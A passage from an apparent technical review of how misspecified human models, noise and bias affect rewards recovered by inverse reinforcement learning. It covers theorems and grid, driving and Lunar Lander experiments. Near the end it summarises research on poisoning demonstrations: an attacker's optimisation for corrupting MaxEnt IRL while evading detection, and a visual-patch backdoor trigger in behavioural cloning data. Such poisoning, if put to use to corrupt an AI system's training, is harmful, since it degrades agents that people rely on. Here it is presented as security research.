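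The Boltzmann model and the maximum causal entropy model are each ε-robust to a demonstrator exactly when, for every reward R, the demonstrator acts as the model would for some reward within ε of R. If the demonstrator acts this way, the algorithm recovers that nearby reward, up to harmless differences. Conversely, if the algorithm always returns a reward within ε of the true one, the returned reward is a nearby reward for which the model would act as the demonstrator does.

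In the two-choice example, the coin-flipping demonstrator acts like a model demonstrator with preferences of 1.05 and 0.24 instead of 2.20 and 0.41. The distance between these rewards is only about 0.02. If the demonstrator instead makes the first choice as before but has the habit in the second, the distance is about 0.18. But robustness requires a small distance for every reward the demonstrator might have, so a single large distance rules it out.

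### Why a wrong temperature is harmless

When a demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, an algorithm that assumes the wrong β still recovers a reward at STARC distance zero from the true one. Action probabilities in this model depend only on β times the actions' values, and multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every value by the same number. So if the demonstrator acts with β = 2 and the algorithm assumes β = 1, doubling the true reward reproduces the behaviour exactly. Any other reward that fits equally well differs from the doubled reward only in ways that the STARC distance ignores. The same argument works for maximum causal entropy, where the temperature is the weight on the bonus for randomising.

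The scale of the reward can still matter later. If a developer trains the new agent with a fixed bonus for randomising, doubling the reward makes the agent less random. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that the rescaled reward must also be one the algorithm can return. If the algorithm caps the size of the reward's parameters, matching a very consistent demonstrator may require parameters above the cap. The paper also bounds how far such a demonstrator falls short of the ideal one that the algorithm assumes. The bound grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is a hundred times smaller when β is 10% too high than when it is double the correct value.

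The temperature also has to be the same in every state. Suppose the demonstrator concentrates harder on the second choice, where the preference is weak, acting with β = 6 there and β = 1 in the first. The log-odds are then 2.43 for the weak preference and 2.20 for the strong one, so the algorithm ranks the weak preference as stronger. An agent trained on this reward would make each choice correctly on its own, but would give up the more valuable outcome to get the less valuable one.

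### Why small changes in behaviour can matter

Someone who picks action A over action B 50.25% of the time slightly prefers A, with log-odds of 0.01, and someone who picks A 49.75% of the time prefers B by the same amount. Their behaviour differs by half a percentage point, but their rewards rank the two actions in opposite orders, so the distance between the rewards is 1.

Skalse and Abate turned this observation into a theorem about every behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. However slightly the demonstrator departs from such a model, the model cannot guarantee that the recovered reward's error is below 1, the maximum. The proof considers two very different rewards that produce almost the same policy, and a demonstrator who acts on each as the model would act on the other. The demonstrator's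 behaviour is always close to the model's predictions, but for these two rewards the algorithm recovers the wrong one. Such pairs always exist because rewards like the previous section's 0.001R and −0.001R rank policies in opposite orders, and with a small enough multiplier, continuity makes the two resulting policies almost identical.

Excluding very small rewards does not exclude people who are nearly indifferent, because a reward table can contain large numbers and still express a tiny preference. If A is worth 100.005 and B is worth 99.995, the difference is still 0.01. Adding the same constant to both is a form of potential shaping. In the general proof, Skalse and Abate add a shaping term to both of the tiny rewards to make them as large as required.

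A better restriction would put lower and upper limits on the overall strength of the demonstrator's preferences, measured by the reward's size after removing shaping and the other harmless differences. Under the Boltzmann model in a finite environment, a small enough change in behaviour is then guaranteed to cause only a small error in the recovered reward, because each policy corresponds to only one such reward and the correspondence is continuous in both directions. How small the change must be depends on the environment, and one weak preference among several strong ones can still be reversed.

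### Why the discount rate and the dynamics matter

Developers rarely know exactly how a demonstrator discounts the future, and Skalse and Abate note that published estimates for people vary widely. Their 2024 paper shows that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee nearly correct policies, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022, when they left the question open. If the assumed and actual rates differ at all, and the agent's actions have any influence on where it goes, none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5.

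Their explanation uses an environment with three states, where an agent can go from the start to the end either directly or through a middle state. Suppose 900 is added to any reward for moving from start to middle, and 1,000 is subtracted for moving from middle to end. With a discount rate of 0.9, these changes cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. A demonstrator who discounts at 0.9 therefore behaves as before, and no one can tell from the demonstrations whether the reward includes the extra terms. But an agent that discounts at 0.89 gains 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10 by going through the middle. If the other rewards are around 1, this is enough to determine its route. Reversing the signs makes the agent avoid the middle. Bringing the two rates closer together doesn't remove the problem, because larger extra terms have the same effect.

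The figure of 0.5 comes from the extreme case, where the extra terms are large enough that two rewards produce the same behaviour at one discount rate but rank policies in opposite orders at the other. The distance between these rewards is 1, so any reward the algorithm returns must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

A wrong belief about the environment's dynamics causes a similar problem. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it goes right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any movement with a rightward component and −1 for any with a leftward one. A second reward gives −1 for moving straight right, but 3 and 1 for the two rightward diagonals, and the same values with opposite signs for the leftward movements. The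 average reward for trying to go right is (−1 + 3 + 1)/3 = 1, the same as under the first reward. The two rewards lead to identical behaviour on the slippery grid, but if the floor is not slippery, an agent goes right under the first and left under the second.

The theorem applies even if the assumed dynamics are wrong for only one action in one state, however small the error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends it to every policy that depends on the reward only through the optimal action values. The problem remains even if the reward depends only on the state and action, because such a reward can still include shaping terms averaged over the possible next states, and those averages depend on the dynamics.

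These results describe what an algorithm might return, and the worst cases need unusual rewards, such as the pair of 900 and −1,000. With a narrower family of rewards, the error can be modest. Suppose the only unknown is the size of a prize in the far corner of the five-by-five grid. In the starting cell, the demonstrator chooses between walking to that prize and immediately taking a small prize of known value. If the demonstrator discounts at 0.89 and the algorithm assumes 0.9, its estimate of the far prize is (0.89/0.9)⁷ of the true value, or about 7.5% too low. In an even simpler case from Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper, only one transition carries any reward. The discount rate then doesn't affect which policies are best, so assuming the wrong rate does no harm.

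### When better models guarantee better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also began with a negative result but reached a more optimistic conclusion. They describe a reward by a list of parameters θ and measure the error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They compare the demonstrator with the assumed model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average gap between the log-probabilities that the true policy and the assumed model give to the demonstrator's actions.

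The negative result applies when actions vary continuously, as they do with a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any finite dataset, there is a demonstrator who is as close to the model as desired in every state, but whose true parameters are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. Every recorded action is also this demonstrator's most likely action, so the dataset does not look like an unlucky sample.

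In one example, an action and the parameter θ are both numbers between 0 and 1. Actions near 0 earn more when θ is low, and actions near 1 earn more when θ is high. The data contains one action, exactly 1, so the algorithm infers that θ is close to 1. But the true θ is close to 0, and the demonstrator has a strange bias. Whenever θ is below 0.001, the bias multiplies the probability density in a tiny interval around the recorded action by a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, this barely changes the overall policy, so the KL divergence between the biased and unbiased policies is small.

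The construction proves less than it seems to, because the demonstrator would almost never produce this dataset. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the demonstrator chooses an action inside it less than once in a thousand tries. The recorded action is the most likely one only in the sense that the probability density is highest there. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and doubt that it would occur in practice.

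They then prove a positive result. Let θ* be the true parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. On average over datasets, and with the KL divergence averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(true policy ‖ assumed model)].

The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the curve of any action's log-probability against a reward parameter to bend downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly, this means that there must be one best fit, and that the fit must get steadily worse in every direction away from it.

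With unlimited data, the inferred parameters are those with which the assumed model fits the demonstrator best. Because the curve bends by at least c, parameters at a distance d from them fit worse by at least c·d²/2. With the true parameters, the model falls short of a perfect description of the demonstrator by exactly the KL divergence, so they fit worse than the inferred parameters by at most the KL divergence. If d is the distance between the true and inferred parameters, then c·d²/2 is at most the KL divergence, and rearranging gives the bound.

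Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity for both the model and the demonstrator, but this argument needs it only for the model. This matters because a demonstrator who sometimes chooses actions at random violates the assumption. They occasionally take even very bad actions, so the log-probability levels off as actions get worse instead of continuing to curve downwards.

In the first choice of the coin-flip example, the divergence between the true policy (74%) and what the model predicts for the true reward (90%) is 0.104. With two actions, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better action. If no preference is stronger than 90%, the minimum curvature c is 0.09. The bound on the squared error is then 2 × 0.104/0.09, or about 2.3, and the actual squared error is (2.20 − 1.05)², or about 1.3. But if the family includes preferences as strong as 99.99%, c falls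 to 0.0001 and the bound rises to about 2,000, which is too large to be useful.

Strong log-concavity is a less natural assumption in tasks with several steps. An action's value is the value of the best route that follows it, and that route can change as a parameter θ changes. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where going up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Strong log-concavity rules out an action becoming less attractive and then more attractive again as θ rises.

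### Why the two papers disagree

The conflict is clearest for the discount rate and the dynamics. Hong and colleagues derive corollaries in which the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in either. Together with their main bound, these corollaries imply that a small error in the discount rate leads to a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate, however, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can have a very large effect.

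Both can be right, because they make different assumptions about which rewards are possible. Suppose that one of the parameters in the three-state environment is the size of the extra terms, which were 900 and −1,000 in the example. When the algorithm assumes a discount rate of 0.9, every value of this parameter fits the demonstrations equally well. The curve is flat in that direction, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound does not apply. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single set of parameters fits best, which rules out this ambiguity. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and say that they made it to study misspecification separately. But in Skalse and Abate's examples, ambiguity and misspecification can't be separated, because the ambiguity does harm only when the discount rate is wrong.

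Which distance is used also matters. In the first choice, coin flips cause a squared parameter error of 1.3 but don't change which option is preferred. In the second, the habit causes a squared error of 0.66 but reverses the preference. Parameter distance therefore makes the more harmful error look smaller. Skalse and Abate's distance avoids this problem, but it ignores scale. If a reward consists of a single preference, their distance treats reversing it as equally serious whether the outcomes are almost equally good or are a safe drive and a crash. Hong and colleagues avoided measuring the performance of a trained agent because some test environments can greatly amplify small errors in the reward.

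Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward, while Hong and colleagues average over datasets and over the states that the demonstrator visits. A developer usually cares about likely cases, so the worst case may be too strict a standard. Skalse and Abate explain that robustness within a smaller set of rewards is enough if the true reward very probably belongs to that set and the algorithm also picks its answer from it. They mention simple rewards as a possible set, but they don't work out whether the standard models are robust on it.

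How a developer represents the reward therefore largely determines which result is more relevant. A reward made of a few weights on well-chosen features may have no flat directions, and then improving the behavioural model should improve the reward. A large neural network that scores every transition can represent many shaping terms, so it is closer to Skalse and Abate's setting. The developer can check for flat directions by changing the reward's parameters and seeing whether the fit changes.

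A narrow family of rewards may not include the true reward, and may be unable to describe a biased demonstrator at all. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives an example with a simulated driver who pays limited attention to some objects. The researchers fitted rewards to 100 of the driver's trajectories, also adjusting the temperature, the rate of random choices and the discount rate, but no combination captured the behaviour. A developer can tell from such a poor fit that something is wrong, whereas a more flexible reward could have hidden the bias.

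Later papers sometimes make the theory sound more negative than it is. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper as showing that a wrong behavioural model almost always leads to an incorrect reward. This is true if a correct reward must rank every policy correctly, but not if it only needs to have the same best policies as the true reward.

### Preferences or irrationality?

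When someone picks the worse action 60% of the time, the data fits either a bad habit or a preference for that action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an algorithm cannot learn a demonstrator's biases and reward together from behaviour alone, without assuming a behavioural model in advance.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward and a planner that turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. Observers see only the policy, and any reward is compatible with it, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. Watching for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

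Scientists often face many explanations for the same data and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They found several absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner just produces the observed behaviour.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
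- The person gets a reward of −1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation of a person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and some explanations contain hardly anything else. A realistic explanation must also specify the person's biases in detail. For example, a full description of the planner would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

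They also showed that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite. Someone who walks to the far corner of the grid may want to be there and plan well, or hate being there and plan as badly as possible. Turning one explanation into the other takes only two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. But an agent trained on the second reward would stay away from the corner.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that the possible loss is large. Whatever policy an agent follows, there is some reward compatible with the evidence for which the agent's regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. This is again the worst case, in which the observer has no information about the planner.

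The claim that realistic explanations are much more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples from psychology. Complexity also depends on the programming language used to write the explanations, and an odd enough language could make the realistic one the shortest. The argument about opposite rewards is stronger because it only requires a language in which a minus sign is easy to write.

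Two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful to a physicist, but two such explanations of a person's behaviour may not be equally useful to a developer, who separates the reward from the planner and gives it to a new agent. One explanation may say that the person plans perfectly for some reward, and another that the person plans as badly as possible for the opposite reward. Both predict the same actions from the person, but a new agent that plans well would behave in opposite ways depending on which reward it received. This difference is a reply to the objection that the argument proves too much because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain observations by combining laws with starting conditions, and a preference for simple theories has served them well even though absurd combinations exist, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happened.

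Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that an algorithm needs some of them too.

Later work has tried to find out how few assumptions are enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) first assumes that a person uses the same planner for every task. This rules out some absurd explanations, but not the one in which the person always wants the opposite and always plans as badly as possible. The paper therefore also assumes that the planner is close to optimal. Together, the two assumptions exclude the opposite reward, but they don't necessarily settle the 60% choice, because someone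 who is close to optimal overall could have either a bad habit in one minor decision or a slightly unusual preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead works with the whole set of rewards that a suboptimal demonstrator leaves possible.

A third explanation is that the person has ordinary preferences and plans well but knew something that the record leaves out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives healthcare as an example. A doctor may respond to something about a patient that never enters the database, and a sensible treatment then looks like a mistake or a strange preference. The paper's method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If a small change is enough, a developer has reason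 to ask the doctor what the record is missing before trusting the reward.

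## Experiments with deliberately corrupted and biased demonstrations

Theory predicts that a Boltzmann model can tolerate random slips and that habits can mislead it. It doesn't predict how often habits cause damage in ordinary tasks. To find out, researchers add known errors to simulated demonstrations, run an IRL algorithm on them and see what goes wrong.

### The smallest reward error and the worst behaviour

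Perdikis did this on the five-by-five grid with the three errors described in the first section: random actions, a random bias that every demonstration repeats, and a share of bad trajectories among good ones. In each run, a maximum entropy algorithm received 200 trajectories and returned one reward for each cell. Perdikis then computed the best policy for those rewards and followed it from the starting corner. A run counted as a failure if the policy had not reached the far corner after 25,000 steps. Perdikis did 100 runs at each noise level.

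Perdikis also measured how much this reward differed from the one that the same algorithm recovers from clean demonstrations. The measure is the difference in each cell as a percentage of the clean-demonstration reward, averaged over the cells.

| Error | Highest level tested | Largest average reward deviation | Failures to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 80% of steps | about 120% | none below 70%, 2 in 100 at 70%, 17 in 100 at 80% |
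| Bad trajectories | 80% of trajectories | just over 60% | none |
| Random bias | 40% of state-action pairs | about 35% | some even at 5%, and more from 15% upwards |

The random bias changed the reward least but did the most harm to behaviour. Bad trajectories changed the reward almost twice as much but caused no failures. When an agent reached the corner, its path was close to the clean one under all three errors, so a developer who looked only at the successful runs would have seen little difference between them.

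Like any cell-by-cell comparison of rewards, the deviation measure can be small even when the recovered reward leads to very different behavior. In the earlier grid example, an extra 0.1 of reward in the starting cell was enough to keep the agent there for good.

Random slips weaken the inferred preferences everywhere but mostly preserve the ranking of routes, while the bias distorts the moves made from the same cells in every trajectory. If the demonstrators step back from one of these cells as often as they step forward, they keep returning to it. Maximum entropy IRL fits rewards to reproduce these frequent visits, so it may give the cell itself a high reward. This probably explains the failures, though Perdikis did not test it.

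It would also explain why failures were only occasional at low levels. Suppose each cell has one best move, which the unbiased expert always takes. The bias makes a wrong move as likely as the best one only if it resets the probabilities of both. At the 5% level, this happens in about 0.7% of cells, so about one run in six contains such a cell. At the 40% level, it happens in nearly a third of cells. Each run in effect draws a new expert with different habits, and the reward deviation did vary much more between runs for the bias than for the other errors.

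### How much the grid experiment proves

The percentages in the table's second column are not on a common scale. Half the moves in a bad trajectory are wrong, so even when 80% of trajectories are bad, fewer than half of all recorded moves are wrong. A random action is the best move a quarter of the time, so at most 67% of actions need to be random to produce the same share of wrong moves. Perdikis found no failures from random actions at such levels either. The algorithm's apparent resilience to bad trajectories may therefore be the same result as its resilience to random actions, expressed on a different scale.

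The main lesson doesn't depend on matching the levels, because it comes from comparing deviations with failures directly. But the deviations are averages over 100 runs, and the bias runs were so scattered that the failures may have occurred in the runs where the reward moved furthest. The experiment shows that average deviation ranks the three kinds of error wrongly, but deviation might still pick out the bad runs within one kind.

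The percentage measure also gives too much weight to changes in small rewards. A rise in a cell's reward from 0.01 to 0.05 counts as a 400% deviation, while halving the reward at the goal counts as 50%. And because the baseline is itself a recovered reward, any mistake the algorithm makes on clean data appears in both rewards being compared and cancels out.

Reaching the corner is also an easy test. The agent starts where the demonstrators started, on a grid without obstacles or penalties, and almost any reward that rises towards the far corner will lead it there. Perdikis concluded that up to 70% random actions are acceptable and that 20% optimal trajectories are enough. Those figures apply to this grid, and even there, zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Perdikis acknowledged that a more complex environment might reveal other problems and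 suggested adding obstacles and negative rewards.

Shrestha's (2025) master's thesis from the University of Southern Mississippi, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Noisy Observations*, showed that noise in parts of the demonstrations makes adversarial IRL perform worse. In four standard simulated environments, two corrected versions of the method overcame the noise when the aim was to learn the reward but did less well at reproducing the expert's behaviour, so the two results differed here too.

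*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), however, lists lower sensitivity to suboptimal demonstrations among the advantages of adversarial IRL. The two statements are compatible, because performing a task poorly is a different problem from recording it with errors. Neither problem explains the failures of adversarial IRL in the PointMaze experiment, where the demonstrations came from an expert and had no added errors. An experiment on noise therefore needs a control with clean demonstrations. Without one, researchers may mistake the algorithm's own weaknesses for effects of the noise.

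### When noise does more damage than bias

The grid results might suggest that bias is always worse than noise. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* contains results that point the other way. The researchers simulated six demonstrators on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carry a positive or negative reward:

- an optimal planner;
- a myopic planner, who considers only the near future;
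- an overconfident planner, who underestimates the chance of slipping;
- an underconfident planner, who overestimates it;
- a "naive" planner, who overvalues immediate rewards and doesn't foresee giving in to temptation, and so may stop at a small reward on the way to a large one;
- a "sophisticated" planner, who has the same weakness but foresees it, and takes a longer and riskier route to avoid the small reward.

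They also created a noisy version of each, which chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule.

To infer a reward, the researchers needed a model of how the demonstrator plans. In one approach, they trained a neural network to plan like an optimal agent or a Boltzmann agent, then searched for the reward that made the network reproduce the demonstrations. In another, they trained the network on the demonstrator's own behaviour. For one version of this, they supplied the true rewards for 7,000 tasks and inferred the rewards for another 1,000. For a second version, they supplied no rewards, started from a network that planned optimally, and adjusted the network and the rewards together. They also tried an exact planning algorithm that assumes near-optimal behaviour.

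The scores below are the true reward collected by an agent that plans perfectly for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Network, learned from known rewards | Network, learned with the rewards | Exact planner, assumes near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
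| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Noisy, no other bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

With the exact planner, overconfidence barely reduces the value of the recovered reward, while noise alone destroys nearly all of it. Perdikis found the reverse. The results differ because a model that assumes near-optimal choices can only fit random ones by changing the reward, while maximum entropy IRL can account for them as noise.

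The task also partly explains why the biases had a mild effect. The researchers suggest that if a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, an algorithm that assumes optimality can identify it, and an agent can earn nearly the maximum by going there and staying. A myopic demonstrator may never set out for the best square, and it gave the lowest score of the six noiseless demonstrators with the exact planner.

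The paper concludes that the benefit of learning a demonstrator's biases is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. For an optimal demonstrator, this loss is about 10 percentage points. But across all twelve demonstrators, the learned planners do much better than the exact one, because the exact one fails on noisy demonstrations. A fairer comparison would use an exact planner that assumes the right amount of noise, but the experiment doesn't include one for the noisy demonstrators.

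Another variant illustrates in practice Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone cannot separate a reward from a planner. When the researchers trained the planner and the rewards together without starting from an optimal planner, the agent collected only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet this variant was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves. The exact planner, whose inferred reward led the agent to collect 98.1% of the maximum, predicted only 25.7%, not much better than guessing among the five available actions. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers accuracy for every variant, but that can't account for a reversal of this size. The variant had learned to imitate the demonstrator with the wrong division between reward and planner, and the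 new agent received only the reward.

### Biases that reveal more about the reward

Some scores in the table are higher with noise than without it. When the planner had learned from known rewards, the score for naive demonstrators was 91.1% without noise and 98.5% with it. One possible explanation, from *Human irrationality*, is that mistakes can carry information. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, however strong the preference, while a Boltzmann chooser picks it more often when the preference is strong. The paper proves that in some tasks perfectly rational behaviour gives no information about the reward, while Boltzmann behaviour identifies it completely.

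To see how common this is, the researchers built biased planners, each by changing one part of the equation that defines optimal planning. The changes affected how the planner picks the best action, its model of the effects of actions, how it values gains and losses, how it adds up rewards over time, or how it discounts the future. The first test used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. They gave the algorithm the type and strength of the demonstrator's bias, and it calculated the exact probability of each reward given the demonstrations.

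They scored the result by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward, so lower is better. With trajectories of 30 steps, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting that gave a lower log loss than perfect rationality. An optimistic demonstrator, who overestimates the chance of good outcomes, was the most informative. These results are for the best setting of each bias, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

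A demonstrator's bias can help an observer infer rewards. In one example, a five-by-five grid of ice with holes has a large reward worth 4 and a smaller, closer one worth either 0 or 1. A rational demonstrator walks around a hole to the large reward in both cases, so an observer learns nothing about the smaller one. A myopic demonstrator goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so the observer can tell which value it has.

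The researchers then simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. Before seeing the driver, an algorithm that considers all four equally likely has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four rewards, so the log loss fell by only 0.004. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough. That reduced the log loss by 0.696, about as much as ruling out half of the possibilities. The paper suggests training people to act short-sightedly when they give demonstrations, but this would be hard to justify outside a simulator if it means driving off the road.

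In the same experiment, a more accurate reward again did not produce better behaviour. A second algorithm returned a single reward for each driver, and the researchers measured its similarity to the true reward (where 1 is perfect) and the return from optimising it. Planning three steps ahead gave a similarity of 0.999 and a return of 0.939, while planning five steps ahead gave a similarity of 0.940 and a return of 0.981. At seven steps, the similarity fell to 0.350, but the return was still 0.856.

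All these benefits require the algorithm to model the bias correctly. When the researchers used a Boltzmann model for demonstrators with other biases, the harm was much larger than any difference between correctly modelled biases. In some cases, the log loss was worse than before the algorithm received any demonstrations, so a developer would have done better to discard them. This happens when the algorithm assigns a high probability to the wrong reward. If it starts with four equally likely rewards and then gives the true one a probability of 1%, its log loss rises from 1.39 to 4.61.

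Even a rough model of the demonstrator's bias often gave a better result than assuming Boltzmann rationality. This was usually true when the type of bias was known but its strength was not. It was also usually true when the model had the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as assuming that the demonstrator ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps when they actually discounted future rewards too quickly, or the reverse.

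### How close the model has to be

Hong and colleagues studied how the error in the reward grows as a demonstrator moves away from the assumed model. Their theorems allow for either catastrophic or modest error, depending on the assumptions, so they ran experiments to see which kind of error ordinary biases produce.

In three grid tasks, an agent could reach a distant goal with a reward of 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1. Lava lay along the way, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The algorithm was given everything except the reward at the goal, which it estimated on a scale from 1 to 4. One group of simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of an unintended move, so they headed for the goal too readily. Another group discounted the future too heavily and preferred the waypoint.

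The second bias can make the algorithm underestimate the goal's reward. Suppose that the goal is eight moves further away than the waypoint, that both rewards continue in the same way once the agent arrives, and that every move goes in the intended direction. At the correct discount rate of 0.98, the goal is worth 3 × 0.98⁸, or about 2.6 times as much as the waypoint. To a demonstrator with a discount rate of 0.8, it is worth only about half as much as the waypoint, so the demonstrator prefers the waypoint. An algorithm that assumes a rate of 0.98 infers from this preference that the goal's reward is below about 1.2.

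A bias that large caused a large error in the reward, but Hong and colleagues found no sign that small biases do the same. In all three grids, the reward error grew smoothly, and at most in proportion, with the divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the model's. This divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. The same false belief about slipping produced a larger reward error in one grid than in the others, but it also changed the demonstrator's behaviour more in that grid.

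They repeated the experiment in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots had false beliefs about how much a burst of thrust would accelerate the craft, and others were still learning to fly. The results followed the same pattern.

Finally, Hong and colleagues collected games from ten people and trained one policy to imitate all of them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was well away from the centre. An algorithm that assumed they played well would therefore tend to place the pad too near the centre. The researchers gave the algorithm a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitated human play. The error in the pad's estimated position fell as the share of human play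 increased.

These experiments are good evidence that a small flaw in a behavioural model does not always ruin the reward. But each task had only one unknown number, which limited the damage an error could do. The algorithm could get the size of a prize or the position of a pad wrong, but it could not add a prize somewhere else. Perdikis's algorithm had 25 free numbers, and under a bias it sometimes returned a reward that kept an agent from the goal. Hong and colleagues also evaluated only the recovered parameter and did not train a new agent on the recovered reward.

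The human experiment is also limited because each model in the series blended a good pilot with the policy that generated the data, so every improvement moved the model directly towards that policy. A developer who refines a model of real people doesn't have such a policy to use, and may correct one bias while making another worse.

### Demonstrations written to mislead

*Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, studies contributors who, unlike biased demonstrators, intend to corrupt the reward. The attacker supplies a fraction δ of the demonstrations and wants the agent trained on the recovered reward to perform badly, but must behave enough like the genuine experts to avoid detection.

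Alipanah turned this into an optimisation problem. Let xₜ(s, a) be the probability that the attacker is in state s and takes action a at time t. The attacker chooses these probabilities to

minimise Σ γᵗ xₜ(s, a) R(s), subject to ‖Σ xₜ(s, a) φ(s) − φ_E‖ ≤ ε.

Here R is the true reward, φ(s) lists the features of a state, and φ_E is the experts' average total for each feature per trajectory. The attacker therefore earns as little true reward as possible while keeping its totals within a distance ε of the experts'. Further constraints ensure that the probabilities describe a route the environment allows.

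The limit on ε restricts the attack directly, because maximum entropy IRL fits the reward to these same totals. If the attacker supplies a fraction δ of the data, the average over the dataset moves by at most δ × ε. With 10% of the demonstrations and ε = 1, it moves by at most 0.1. An attacker who matched the experts' totals exactly would have no effect on the reward, however many demonstrations they supplied.

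Alipanah and Pant (2025) report results that fit this account in *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, a poster from the same project. They used 1,000 demonstrations in CliffWorld, a grid with a heavily penalised hazard. When 10% of the demonstrations were malicious, the new agent's average return fell by about 10 units. Return fell almost linearly as either δ or ε increased. An attacker who mimicked the experts closely did little harm, even when supplying a large share of the data.

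The comparison with random noise is the most useful part of the work. Alipanah also inserted trajectories from a random policy, keeping them within the same distance of the experts' totals as the malicious ones. The malicious trajectories reduced the agent's return by much more than the same quantity of random ones. Because the quantity and the distance limit were equal, the difference came from the direction of the corruption.

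CliffWorld agents did badly over a wide range of settings, but agents in Four Rooms, a larger navigation task, did badly only at the highest values of δ and ε. Alipanah also tried to spot the malicious trajectories by training a neural network to compress each trajectory into a few numbers and plotting the results. Genuine and malicious trajectories separated visibly in Four Rooms, but less clearly in CliffWorld, where the attack did more damage.

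These attackers know the true reward and the experts' behaviour, which few real attackers would. But the experiment may also understate the danger, because the attacker minimises the true reward of its own trajectories, which is only a proxy for the loss of the agent that later trains on the recovered reward. An attacker with the same budget who could optimise that loss directly would do at least as much harm.

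An attacker can also corrupt demonstrations without changing the recorded actions. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tests this on agents that copy demonstrations without recovering a reward. The attacker adds a small red patch to the recorded images in which the demonstrator takes a certain action, such as pressing the accelerator. Because the actions are unchanged, checking them for mistakes would not reveal the tampering. After training, showing the agent the patch at well-chosen moments made it perform much worse than showing it at random moments. A reward learned from images might pick up a similar association with the patch, but this experiment did not test that.

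### From simulated errors to people

Almost all of these demonstrators are computer programs. *Human irrationality* gives two reasons for this. First, researchers can't assign a bias to a person, since people have a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists may not have discovered. Second, researchers can't look up a person's true reward. They could ask the person about it, but if they misunderstood how biases affect the answers, they would get the reward wrong without knowing it.

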